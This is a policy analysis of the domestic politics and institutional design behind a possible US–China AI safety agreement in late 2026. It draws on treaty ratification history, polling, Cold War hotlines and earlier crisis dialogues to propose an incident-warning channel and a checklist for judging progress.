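The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, so 34 of the 100 can always block one. This makes it harder for a president to benefit from senators' disagreements over terms. Suppose 45 senators would accept joint testing of AI models but not inspections, 45 would accept inspections but not joint testing, and 10 would accept either. Each proposal would have 55 supporters, so the president could get either one approved under majority rule but neither under the two-thirds rule.

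*The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz 2018) lists fifteen major arms control agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia since 1945. The Senate eventually approved all nine that Republican presidents signed and four of the six that Democrats signed. It never approved SALT II, and it rejected the comprehensive test ban in 1999, with 48 votes for and 51 against. It did not approve two treaties on underground explosions, signed in 1974 and 1976, until 1990.

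Presidents have several ways to avoid the two-thirds vote.

| Form of agreement | Approval it needs in the United States | How it can end | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the Senate | A president can withdraw, and recent ones have done so without a Senate vote | Treaty on missile defences, 1972; President Bush left in 2002 |
| Agreement approved by Congress | A majority in each house, though opponents in the Senate can usually force a 60-vote threshold | A president can withdraw, but any law that carries it out stays until Congress repeals it | SALT I limits on offensive missiles, 1972, which had a five-year term |
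| Executive agreement | The president's consent | A later president can withdraw | Paris climate agreement, which the United States joined in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in 2026 |
| Political commitment | The president's consent | A later president can drop it at any time | Iran nuclear deal, 2015; Trump left in 2018 |

A US president can withdraw from a treaty, but the Senate vote still matters because withdrawing means rejecting something that at least two-thirds of the Senate once supported. An agreement can last without a vote if both governments continue to want it. The 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow was set up by executive agreement, and it has outlasted most of the two countries' arms control treaties.

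The US president can't always commit the country to an agreement alone. Under a 1961 law, only a treaty or an act of Congress can commit the United States to limit its armed forces or armaments in a militarily significant way. A cap on military AI would probably fall under this law, while a cap on commercial data centres might not.

A president who promises to warn China about every serious AI incident may also need Congress to make companies report incidents. Congress could help by voting early, as it did with a 1974 trade law. In that law it promised to accept or reject trade deals without amending them, and in return it got a system of committees through which industry could advise the negotiators. A similar law for AI would show China in advance that the United States was likely to carry out an agreement it signed.

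### Whether hawks have an advantage

Many political scientists think that hawks, who usually favour confrontation, can win domestic support for cooperation more easily than doves can. Richard Nixon, for example, built his career on opposing communism, and he visited communist China in 1972 with little trouble at home. Kreps and colleagues explain this advantage with a formal model and test it on four treaties.

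In their model, a politician judges military spending by

(1 − m) + g × m / (m + f)

where m is the share of resources their own country spends on its armed forces, f is the rival's share, and g is how much the politician cares about gains against the rival. Hawks have a higher g. Suppose both countries spend 0.25 and a treaty would cut both to 0.15. These figures are invented.

| Politician | No treaty | Treaty that the rival keeps | Treaty that the rival breaks |
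|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk (g = 1) | 1.25 | 1.35 | 1.23 |
| Dove (g = 0.64) | 1.07 | 1.17 | 1.09 |

A hawkish president would sign a treaty only if the rival was likely to comply, so senators who lack secret information can infer from the signature that the treaty is probably safe. They can't infer this when a dove signs, because a dove wants to cut spending anyway and would gain even if the rival broke the treaty.

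A dovish president can get round this by winning over a hawkish senator who has access to the same information. That senator usually wants something in return, such as more money for weapons that the treaty doesn't cover. Kreps and colleagues call this concession the ratification premium.

President Carter tried to win Senate support for SALT II, a nuclear arms treaty with the Soviet Union, by raising military spending. Senator Sam Nunn, a respected defence expert, wanted spending to grow by at least 4 to 5 per cent a year above inflation, while Carter had asked for 3. On December 12, 1979, Carter announced an increase of about 4 per cent. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan later that month, and no increase could then have persuaded enough senators that the treaty was safe. President Obama won Senate approval for New START, a 2010 nuclear treaty with Russia, by 71 votes to 26, but only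 after promising $85 billion over ten years to modernise nuclear weapons. Senator Jon Kyl, whom Obama's officials had contacted at least thirty times, still refused to support the treaty, so they had to find another Republican to back it.

Nixon and George W. Bush conceded much less at home for comparable agreements. The presidents' reputations don't explain the whole difference, because relations with Moscow were also better when Nixon and Bush signed, and by 2010 the two American parties were further apart than in Nixon's day.

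Mattes and Weeks (2018) tested the hawk's advantage in a 2017 experiment with a representative sample of 1,200 Americans. They asked participants to imagine a president in 2027 during a tense dispute with China over the Arctic, and described him to some as a hawk and to others as a dove. Half read that he withdrew troops and cancelled military exercises, and the other half read that he kept to the existing policy. The peaceful gesture raised disapproval by 35 percentage points for the dove and 12 for the hawk. When participants then learned that China had responded in a friendly way, the hawk became more popular than if he had kept to the existing policy, while the dove was still less popular than if he had done so.

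This is good evidence that reputation matters, because Mattes and Weeks assigned it at random. But the president in their experiment acted alone, without a treaty or inspections, and voters might punish a dove less for an agreement that also bound China.

The advantage may not extend to dictatorships. In *To Agree or Not to Agree*, Goldfien (2025) argues that autocrats have less need to convince the public, so their willingness to cooperate matters most. The most promising pair would then be a democratic hawk and an autocratic dove, such as Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, or Menachem Begin of Israel and Anwar Sadat of Egypt. But Goldfien chose two successful cases, so we can't tell from them how often such pairs fail.

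Trump and Xi don't fit this pattern well. Xi has no reputation as a dove. Trump sounds like a hawk when he talks about winning the AI race, but many in Congress are tougher on chip exports than he is. They won't assume that a deal with Xi is safe just because Trump signed it, so he might have to give up more to win their support, as a dove would.

### What the public would accept

In February 2026, 63 per cent of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2 per cent too slowly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, found that just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe.

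Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in April 2026 a majority of American voters preferred stricter AI rules even when pollsters raised the possibility of falling behind China. This counters the usual objection that support for such rules would fade if China might win. Many voters may think the United States has little lead left to lose. In a June survey by Pew Research Center (2026), three times as many Americans named China as the more advanced country in AI as named the United States.

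The size of these majorities depends on the question. *The AI Safety Majority*, from the AI Policy Institute, another group that campaigns on AI, reports support ranging from 59 to 78 per cent across eight versions of a question about federal oversight. Views on China are mixed too. American Compass, a conservative think tank, found strong opposition to selling China the most advanced chips. Yet before the Beijing summit, 66 per cent wanted Trump to seek more economic cooperation with China, and 12 per cent wanted a hard line. Even among those the think tank classed as China hawks, 55 per cent favoured cooperation, while 24 per cent favoured further separation.

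There is much less evidence from China. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, including about 2,000 each in China and the United States. Participants chose between pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

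Across all seven countries, putting safety first made people 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal, about four times the effect of making it international or putting governments in charge. People in five countries preferred international rules, while Chinese respondents preferred national ones and Americans had no clear preference. Chinese respondents also leaned towards safety over innovation, but too weakly to rule out chance. Some may have been wary of telling a pollster they disagreed with official policy.

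None of these surveys asked about an AI agreement between the United States and China. People who want safer AI might still reject Chinese inspectors in American data centres. Voters may also pay little attention to an agreement. Just before the Senate voted on New START, 83 per cent of Americans had heard little or nothing about it, according to a poll that Kreps and colleagues cite. Public opinion seems unlikely to stop a modest AI agreement or to make a reluctant Senate accept an ambitious one.

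### When upheaval in a rival helps

Vaynman argues that political upheaval in a rival, such as a new leader, a reshuffled cabinet or public unrest, can make an arms control agreement more likely. Upheaval makes other governments less sure how the rival would act, which gives them a reason to negotiate. They wouldn't negotiate if they were sure it would cheat, and they wouldn't need a formal agreement if they were sure it would behave.

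The table illustrates this with invented values for a government that thinks its rival may be a cheat. Stronger monitoring costs more but reduces the damage if the rival cheats.

| Chance that the rival is a cheat | Informal restraint | Agreement with reporting | Agreement with inspections | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.5 | 8.0 | 5.5 | Informal restraint |
| 20% | 4.0 | 4.8 | 3.8 | Reporting |
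| 50% | −5.0 | −1.5 | 0.5 | Inspections |
| 90% | −17.0 | −9.9 | −3.9 | No restraint (0) |

*Each value combines the payoffs from an honest rival and from a cheat: 10 and −20 for informal restraint, 9 and −12 with reporting, and 6 and −5 with inspections.*

A government that trusted its rival might raise its estimate of the chance that the rival will cheat from 5 to 20 per cent after a new leader takes over. It would then want a written agreement with some reporting, which Vaynman calls hedging. A government that expected cheating might lower its estimate from 90 to 50 per cent. It still wouldn't trust the rival, but it would now think an agreement with strong inspections was worth trying, which Vaynman calls risking.

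Vaynman's main example of risking is the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Reagan's officials were still arguing over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate when they briefed him that September. Gorbachev's advisers had noted in December 1986 that Reagan was in a "serious position" at home. His popularity was falling, his party had lost the midterm elections, and officials had been caught secretly selling arms to Iran. Vaynman infers that Soviet leaders must have wondered whether Reagan was ready to compete less, though she acknowledges precise accounts are scarce.

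The treaty had the strict monitoring that a government taking a risk would want. Each side stationed inspectors outside a missile factory in the other's country, and by 1991 the two had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. The Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5. It lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of a violation.

But good news may have contributed more to the treaty than doubt did. In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped insisting that a deal on these missiles also limit Reagan's planned missile defences. This real concession gave American officials a reason to think better of him. In both explanations the rival looked less certain to cheat than before, so this case alone can't show which mattered more.

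Most political scientists still think uncertainty makes cooperation harder, and some evidence supports that view too. SALT II failed after several unsettling events: a dispute over Soviet troops in Cuba, the hostage crisis in Iran and the invasion of Afghanistan. The United States and the Soviet Union signed another treaty, START I, in July 1991. The Soviet Union broke up that December, and the treaty took effect only in December 1994, after Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had agreed to give up the nuclear weapons on their territory.

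The two views are easier to reconcile if upheaval has different effects before and after an agreement is signed. It can first give governments a reason to reconsider a rival they had written off, but after signing it can remove the people who were supposed to keep the promise. A government that sees a chance for agreement in a rival's politics should therefore move quickly and get the agreement approved before the chance passes.

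### The United States in late 2026

The Trump administration is divided over chip controls. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that these divisions lay behind the new restrictions of November 2026, which the State Department and Bessent's Treasury helped to draft. Trump himself seemed keen to keep selling China less advanced chips.

A new Congress takes office in January, after the November midterm elections. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told The Straits Times that Democrats were signalling they would press for strict chip controls. A treaty would need the votes of 67 senators, almost certainly including many from each party, so Democrats' views on chips would matter whichever party controlled the Senate.

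Gorbachev's advisers studied the 1986 midterms for signs that Reagan might change course, and Chinese officials can do the same with these midterms. If Vaynman is right, the new uncertainty could make them more willing to try an agreement. They may also want to settle matters with Trump while they can. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, called him "Xi's best option". But Trump has only two years left in office. He told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", which offers little reassurance about what happens afterwards.

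Trump also opposes global rules for AI and has been reluctant to slow American companies down. By contrast, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. The bill has not become law. Because it wouldn't bind China, it could lose the votes of lawmakers who would accept the same limits in a treaty.

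Some company leaders want to slow down as well. At the World Economic Forum in January, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind favoured a slower pace but doubted that an international agreement was feasible, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. On November 30, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI published essays calling for more caution. They could play the same role as Schmidt's allies did in 1978, because a Chinese commitment would answer the objection that slowing down only helps China. But senators may suspect the companies' motives.

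Some Americans want limits on AI, some want better relations with China, and some want to deny China chips. Few politicians seem to want both limits on AI and a deal with China, the combination a treaty would need.

### China in late 2026

The standing committee of China's national legislature also has a formal role in ratifying treaties, but it is very unlikely to reject one that Xi supports. Party leaders, ministries and the armed forces make the real decisions earlier. Putnam points out that ratification doesn't have to be democratic. In 1930, for instance, Japan's military had a special role in approving a naval treaty.

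Economic development comes first in Chinese policy, and official comments on the talks reflect this. Trivium China's *US-China AI safety talk comes with conditions* (2026) reports that on June 1 the People's Daily, the party's main newspaper, welcomed cooperation with the United States on AI "development and governance". The report's title indicates that the welcome came with conditions.

Several of China's AI advisers responded to Amodei and Altman at a forum in Hong Kong, according to DonanımHaber, a Turkish technology site. Gao Wen, who sits on a national AI advisory committee, said that development mattered most. He would restrict only systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads an institute for AI development strategy, compared AI to civil aviation, which has safety standards and compulsory incident reports but keeps growing. Xue Lan of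 Tsinghua University said that AI had already begun to help improve itself, and that developers should monitor it more closely instead of slowing down.

These advisers were open to working with the United States on safety. They don't speak for the government, but their position is close to that of the foreign ministry, which has also rejected calls for a slowdown. Gao's exception for systems that change their own goals is useful because many American researchers have a similar worry. Beijing might accept a joint rule on such systems if it didn't look like an attempt to slow AI in general.

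### Who could block an agreement

The table lists the people whose resistance would matter most. The last column is a judgement about what might persuade them, since nobody has yet tried to get an AI agreement approved in either country.

| Who | What they could block | What might bring them round |
|---|---|---|
| 34 US senators | A treaty with binding limits | Support from a hawkish senator who has seen the intelligence, and more money for defence |
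| Members of Congress who favour chip controls | Laws and funding that an agreement needs | A promise that the talks won't loosen the controls |
| Trump | Any agreement, including the present dialogue | A deal between two leaders that creates no global regulator |
| American AI companies | Reports and inspections that depend on their cooperation | The same duties for their competitors, and protection for their secrets |
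| Xi and other party leaders | Any agreement | Terms that China helped to write and that leave most development alone |
| Chinese armed forces | Limits on military AI, and inspections near their bases | Inspections that avoid those bases, and a clear order from Xi |
| Chinese ministries and laboratories | Access to data centres, and full reports of incidents | Protection for their secrets, and some relief from chip controls |

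An incident channel would face few of these obstacles, whereas a binding limit on training would have to get past everyone listed in the table. The channel needs no treaty, it fits Gong's comparison with aviation, and Trump and Xi have already endorsed it. Its weak point in the United States is reporting by companies, which may require a law.

Chips could make it unusually hard for a president to give senators what they want in return for ratifying an AI treaty. Carter and Obama won votes for arms treaties by promising more defence spending, and Moscow doesn't seem to have objected. For an AI treaty, senators might ask for tighter chip controls, which would deny China one of the main things it wants. A president would do better to offer funding for cyber defences or government testing of AI models, which would protect the United States without holding China back.

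## Protecting the talks from crises and judging their progress

An unrelated event can stop talks even when they have a good agenda and supporters in both capitals. This has happened to US–China dialogues several times. Officials preparing the AI talks can learn from which dialogues stopped and how long they took to recover.

### What happened to earlier US–China dialogues

After Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan on August 2 and 3, 2022, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2022) announced eight countermeasures on August 5. It cancelled talks between regional military commanders, defence policy talks and meetings on safety at sea. It suspended climate talks and cooperation on illegal immigrants, legal assistance in criminal cases, transnational crime and drugs.

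The climate talks resumed after about three months, when Biden and Xi met in Bali, and the military and drug talks resumed after about 15 months, when the two met in California. The ministry's list did not include trade. The American government had been pressing for help with drugs and for safer military encounters, so the Chinese government may have chosen the talks it thought the United States would miss most. If so, the AI incident channel is an obvious target, because the United States proposed it.

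China reacted similarly in May 1999, after American aircraft bombed its embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. It broke off military contacts and talks on arms control and human rights. It also halted negotiations on joining the World Trade Organization, but it wanted to join, and it reached a deal with the United States that November.

The United States has cut contacts too. In April 2001 an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan Island, and China held the American crew for 11 days. Donald Rumsfeld, the US defence secretary, then restricted military contacts with China. Organisers therefore need to plan for either government leaving the talks.

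### The call China declined in 2023

On February 4, 2023, an American fighter shot down a suspected Chinese spy balloon off South Carolina. CNN (2023) reports that the Pentagon immediately asked for a call between Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin and his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, and that China declined. Kimmel says that Austin tried to use the Defense Telephone Link, a line the two governments had set up for crises, and that the Chinese military did not connect the call.

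A Chinese spokesman, quoted by The Washington Times (2023), said that the American use of force had "failed to create a proper atmosphere" for dialogue, which suggests that the equipment wasn't the problem. The American government thought a line was most useful when relations were bad, but the Chinese government treated a conversation as something the United States had to earn.

A minister can easily refuse a call from a counterpart because both have to agree to speak, and answering can look like accepting the other side's account of events. A written message to a duty officer arrives whether or not a minister wants to talk. The AI channel should probably use written messages like this, with calls between leaders as an extra.

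The balloon case is weak evidence of how China would act in a real emergency. The balloon was already down when Austin asked to talk, so China lost little by refusing. China might behave differently if an American AI agent were still moving through its power grid.

### The Moscow–Washington hotline

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the American government took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct communications line the following June and had it working by the end of August.

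The hotline connected teleprinters, not telephones as is often assumed. Each side wrote in its own language, which gave translators time to work and leaders time to think. Military operators and translators staffed the American end day and night. The two sides exchanged test messages every hour, often passages from literature, so they would have noticed a fault quickly.

Leaders used the hotline in earnest during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, exchanging about 20 messages in six days. On June 8, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*. American carriers sent aircraft towards the ship, and President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, what the aircraft were doing. An AI channel would similarly need to let a government explain an alarming event before its rival can misread it.

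Practice hadn't prepared everyone for Kosygin's first message. The American terminal was in the Pentagon, so when the message came in, the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had to get the line extended to the White House. A drill that included the president's staff would have exposed this problem earlier.

Both governments kept using the hotline, including during the Middle East war of 1973, though nobody can show that it prevented a war. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to send warnings about cyber incidents through their nuclear risk reduction centres, which already had staff on duty. The Obama administration used that link in October 2016 to complain about Russian interference in the American election. Using an existing military line for messages about AI might be quicker than setting up a new one, though the officers on duty would need technical help.

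### Incidents at Sea

In the 1960s American and Soviet ships regularly harassed each other, and in May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with two Soviet warships in two days. The Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972 gave crews specific rules, such as not aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships as if to attack, and keeping a safe distance when following a foreign vessel. Naval attachés passed on complaints, and officers from the two navies met every year to review the incidents.

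Both navies reported fewer dangerous encounters afterwards. Better relations in the early 1970s may explain part of the drop, but the yearly reviews continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 and after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. A quarrel that followed the killing of an American officer in East Germany delayed the 1985 review. The agreement had little effect on deliberate confrontations. In 1988 two Soviet ships bumped American warships in the Black Sea to contest the Americans' right to sail there.

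The United States and China made their own maritime agreement in 1998. It also provided for yearly meetings, but China cancelled them in 2022, so a schedule alone is evidently not enough to keep talks going. The United States and the Soviet Union both had fleets around the world and wanted them safe, whereas Chinese officers have often argued that safety rules make it easier for the United States to spy near China's coast. Chinese officials could raise a similar objection to an AI channel if they came to see it as a way for careless American laboratories to excuse their accidents. They would be less likely to object if Chinese laboratories also had incidents that their government wanted to explain.

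The maritime group is meeting again. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that it met in Shanghai from November 18 to 20, and that a crisis communications group met in Washington on November 2 and 3. The two militaries are also drafting a memorandum on preventing accidents, but slowly, because American officials disagree about it.

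### What would protect the AI talks

Organisers have five main ways to protect the talks, and each has a price.

| Choice | What it guards against | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Standing working group | A complaint that has nowhere to go and ends the talks | Time from a small number of experts, who may go on meeting without results |
| Fixed calendar | Officials letting meetings lapse | A cancelled date becomes an easy way to protest |
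| Separation from trade talks | Quarrels over tariffs, minerals or chips | Less attention from senior officials |
| Leaders' backing | Ministries that would rather do nothing | The talks may not outlast the leaders |
| Deadlines | Stalling | The more eager government may accept poor terms |

A working group is most useful when one side thinks the other has broken a promise. Egel and Vaynman (2021) note in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* that arms agreements between Washington and Moscow have included joint commissions for such disputes since 1972. The Soviet Union broke that year's treaty on missile defences by building a large radar at Krasnoyarsk. The commission did not resolve the dispute quickly, and it lasted until 1989, but the treaty survived and the two governments negotiated the INF Treaty in the meantime.

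Egel and Vaynman also argue that arms control does not have to wait for good relations. The INF Treaty came out of a tense period and the 1972 agreements out of a calmer one, so protecting talks from crises matters more than waiting for relations to improve.

The United States and China already have a standing body for trade. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that their Board of Trade, set up after the May summit, first met by video on November 13 and that its agricultural group was due to meet soon. The AI dialogue came out of the same summit but has no public equivalent. Kimmel suggests a working group on one or two narrow subjects, as the governments did for nuclear command and control in 2024.

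It is harder to decide whether to separate AI talks from trade talks. Suppose that in any year there is a 30 per cent chance of a trade quarrel that stops the trade talks, and a 20 per cent chance of a political crisis that stops all talks. If the two risks are independent, AI talks held within the trade talks have a 56 per cent chance of running uninterrupted through the year, and separate AI talks have an 80 per cent chance. But the 2022 list suggests that China may spare talks it values. If it wants the tariff truce more than an AI dialogue, combining the two could protect the AI dialogue.

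A reasonable compromise would be for Bessent and He to sponsor the dialogue while the incident channel has its own office and staff, so that the channel could keep working if the trade talks stopped. Triolo told VOA that its durability in tense periods would depend on how the governments protect sensitive information. A rule that neither government may publish the other's warnings would help, since officials will hesitate to send a warning they expect the other side to publish.

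The presidents' backing has helped protect the talks so far. The United States tightened its chip controls on November 16, three days before the Shenzhen summit, and the summit went ahead. But this protection depends on the presidents themselves. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, said in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* that Trump is now less able to deliver what he promised.

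### Negotiating for side effects

These protections don't help if a government doesn't want an agreement. In *How Nations Negotiate* (1964), Fred Iklé pointed out that governments often negotiate for what he called side effects, such as staying in contact, learning about the other side, misleading it, making propaganda or impressing third countries. Some of these aims are harmless, and a government can have them while also wanting a deal.

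A government can gain so much from delay that it won't sign an agreement. Suppose it expects its rival to hold back new export controls for as long as they are talking, and that this is worth 2 points a month. An agreement would be worth 15 points but would end that benefit. If the talks can last a year, stalling is worth 24 points, so the government does better by not signing. A six-month deadline reduces the value of stalling to 12 points, which makes signing the better choice.

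The deadline works only if each government believes the other is willing to leave the talks. But it doesn't have to be rigid. Negotiators extended the deadline for the Iran nuclear talks several times before reaching a deal in July 2015.

A government that is mainly after side effects tends to behave in recognisable ways:

- Its delegates ask detailed questions and answer few.
- It sends people who can't agree to anything, and they return without new instructions.
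- It repeats a proposal in public after the other side has rejected it for a known reason.
- It wants a meeting just before its rival decides on something, such as new export rules, and loses interest afterwards.

A divided or overworked government may do all of these things by accident. One way to tell whether they are deliberate is to propose something small that both sides say they want, such as exchanging a test message on a particular day. A government that wants warnings has little reason to refuse, but one that only wants to be seen negotiating will probably agree in principle and never set a date.

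Motives can also change. The Soviet Union proposed a nuclear test ban in 1955 largely as propaganda, yet it signed a limited ban eight years later. Talks with an insincere party may still be worth continuing if they require few resources and don't delay anything else.

### A checklist for judging talks

Officials can call almost any meeting constructive, so the checklist relies on things that an observer inside the talks, and sometimes one outside them, could confirm.

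- **Timing:** leaders say, at least to each other, that an agreement would make their own country safer.
- **Contacts:** a question sent between meetings gets an answer from someone who can speak for the government.
- **Participants:** each delegation has one person who can judge a technical proposal and another who can get it approved.
- **Agenda:** both governments give the same short list of topics.
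- **Terms:** teams from the two countries, working separately, classify the same past events in the same way.
- **Verification:** each government can say what evidence would reveal a broken promise, and has practised collecting it.
- **Domestic support:** the legislators, ministries and companies that would have to carry out an agreement have accepted particular duties.
- **Protection from crises:** a meeting takes place on its planned date in spite of a public quarrel.

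The table applies these signs to the US–China dialogue in early December 2026. It uses only public information, so some of the marks may be too low if there have been secret preparations.

| Condition | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Partly met | Both governments want warnings, but neither argues publicly that limits would make it safer |
| Contacts | Met | The presidents have met three times since May, and officials have been in touch between meetings |
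| Participants | Partly met | Bessent and He have access to their presidents, but neither side has announced technical or defence deputies |
| Agenda | Partly met | Bessent has listed incidents, testing and human control, while China has published no detailed list |
| Terms | Not met | The governments have no public definition of an incident |
| Verification | Not met | Neither has explained how it would check the military understanding, and no drill of the channel has come to light |
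| Domestic support | Partly met | Both presidents back the channel, but the new Congress may not, and companies' duties are unsettled |
| Protection from crises | Not met | The dialogue depends on the trade talks and has no public calendar or standing group |

Adding up the marks would be misleading, because an incident channel needs fewer of these conditions than a binding limit does. The lowest marks are also among the easiest to raise, since the governments could write a definition and set a calendar without giving up any chips or models.

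### What would count as progress

The experts VOA interviewed set a low standard for the November round. They thought an initial exchange about recent incidents, safety practices and each side's view of the risks would show the governments were serious. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University called this conversation the "low-hanging fruit".

That was a fair standard for a first round, but the two governments have now promised the channel twice over, in September's announcements and in Bessent's November speech. The official Chinese account of Shenzhen, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says that the two sides will draw up an action plan for the whole relationship, and it mentions AI risks but not the channel. Another general promise would add nothing. To count as progress, the next round should produce a short text, the same in both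 languages, that contains:

- a definition of an incident that requires a warning
- the office that will send and receive warnings in each country, with technical staff on duty
- the date of a first test message, followed by a regular schedule of tests
- the date of the next meeting, and a small working group to prepare it

The first test message would do more than the text, because it would bring the channel close to a working procedure, the fourth rung of the ladder. An exercise based on a past break-in would be better still. Each government could send the warning it would have wanted to receive, and the working group could compare how long each warning took to reach someone with authority to act.

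A statement that humans will control AI would count as progress only if it specified which decisions it covered. A longer list of topics or a fourth summit at which the presidents praise the dialogue would not count.

The dialogue will soon face a test of how well it is protected. The tariff truce ends on January 10, 2027, and the dispute over chips is getting worse. *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (News, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress on December 3 that he believed smugglers were getting the company's chips into China. If the truce lapses or new controls follow, and the AI officials still meet as scheduled, the last row of the table would deserve a better mark.
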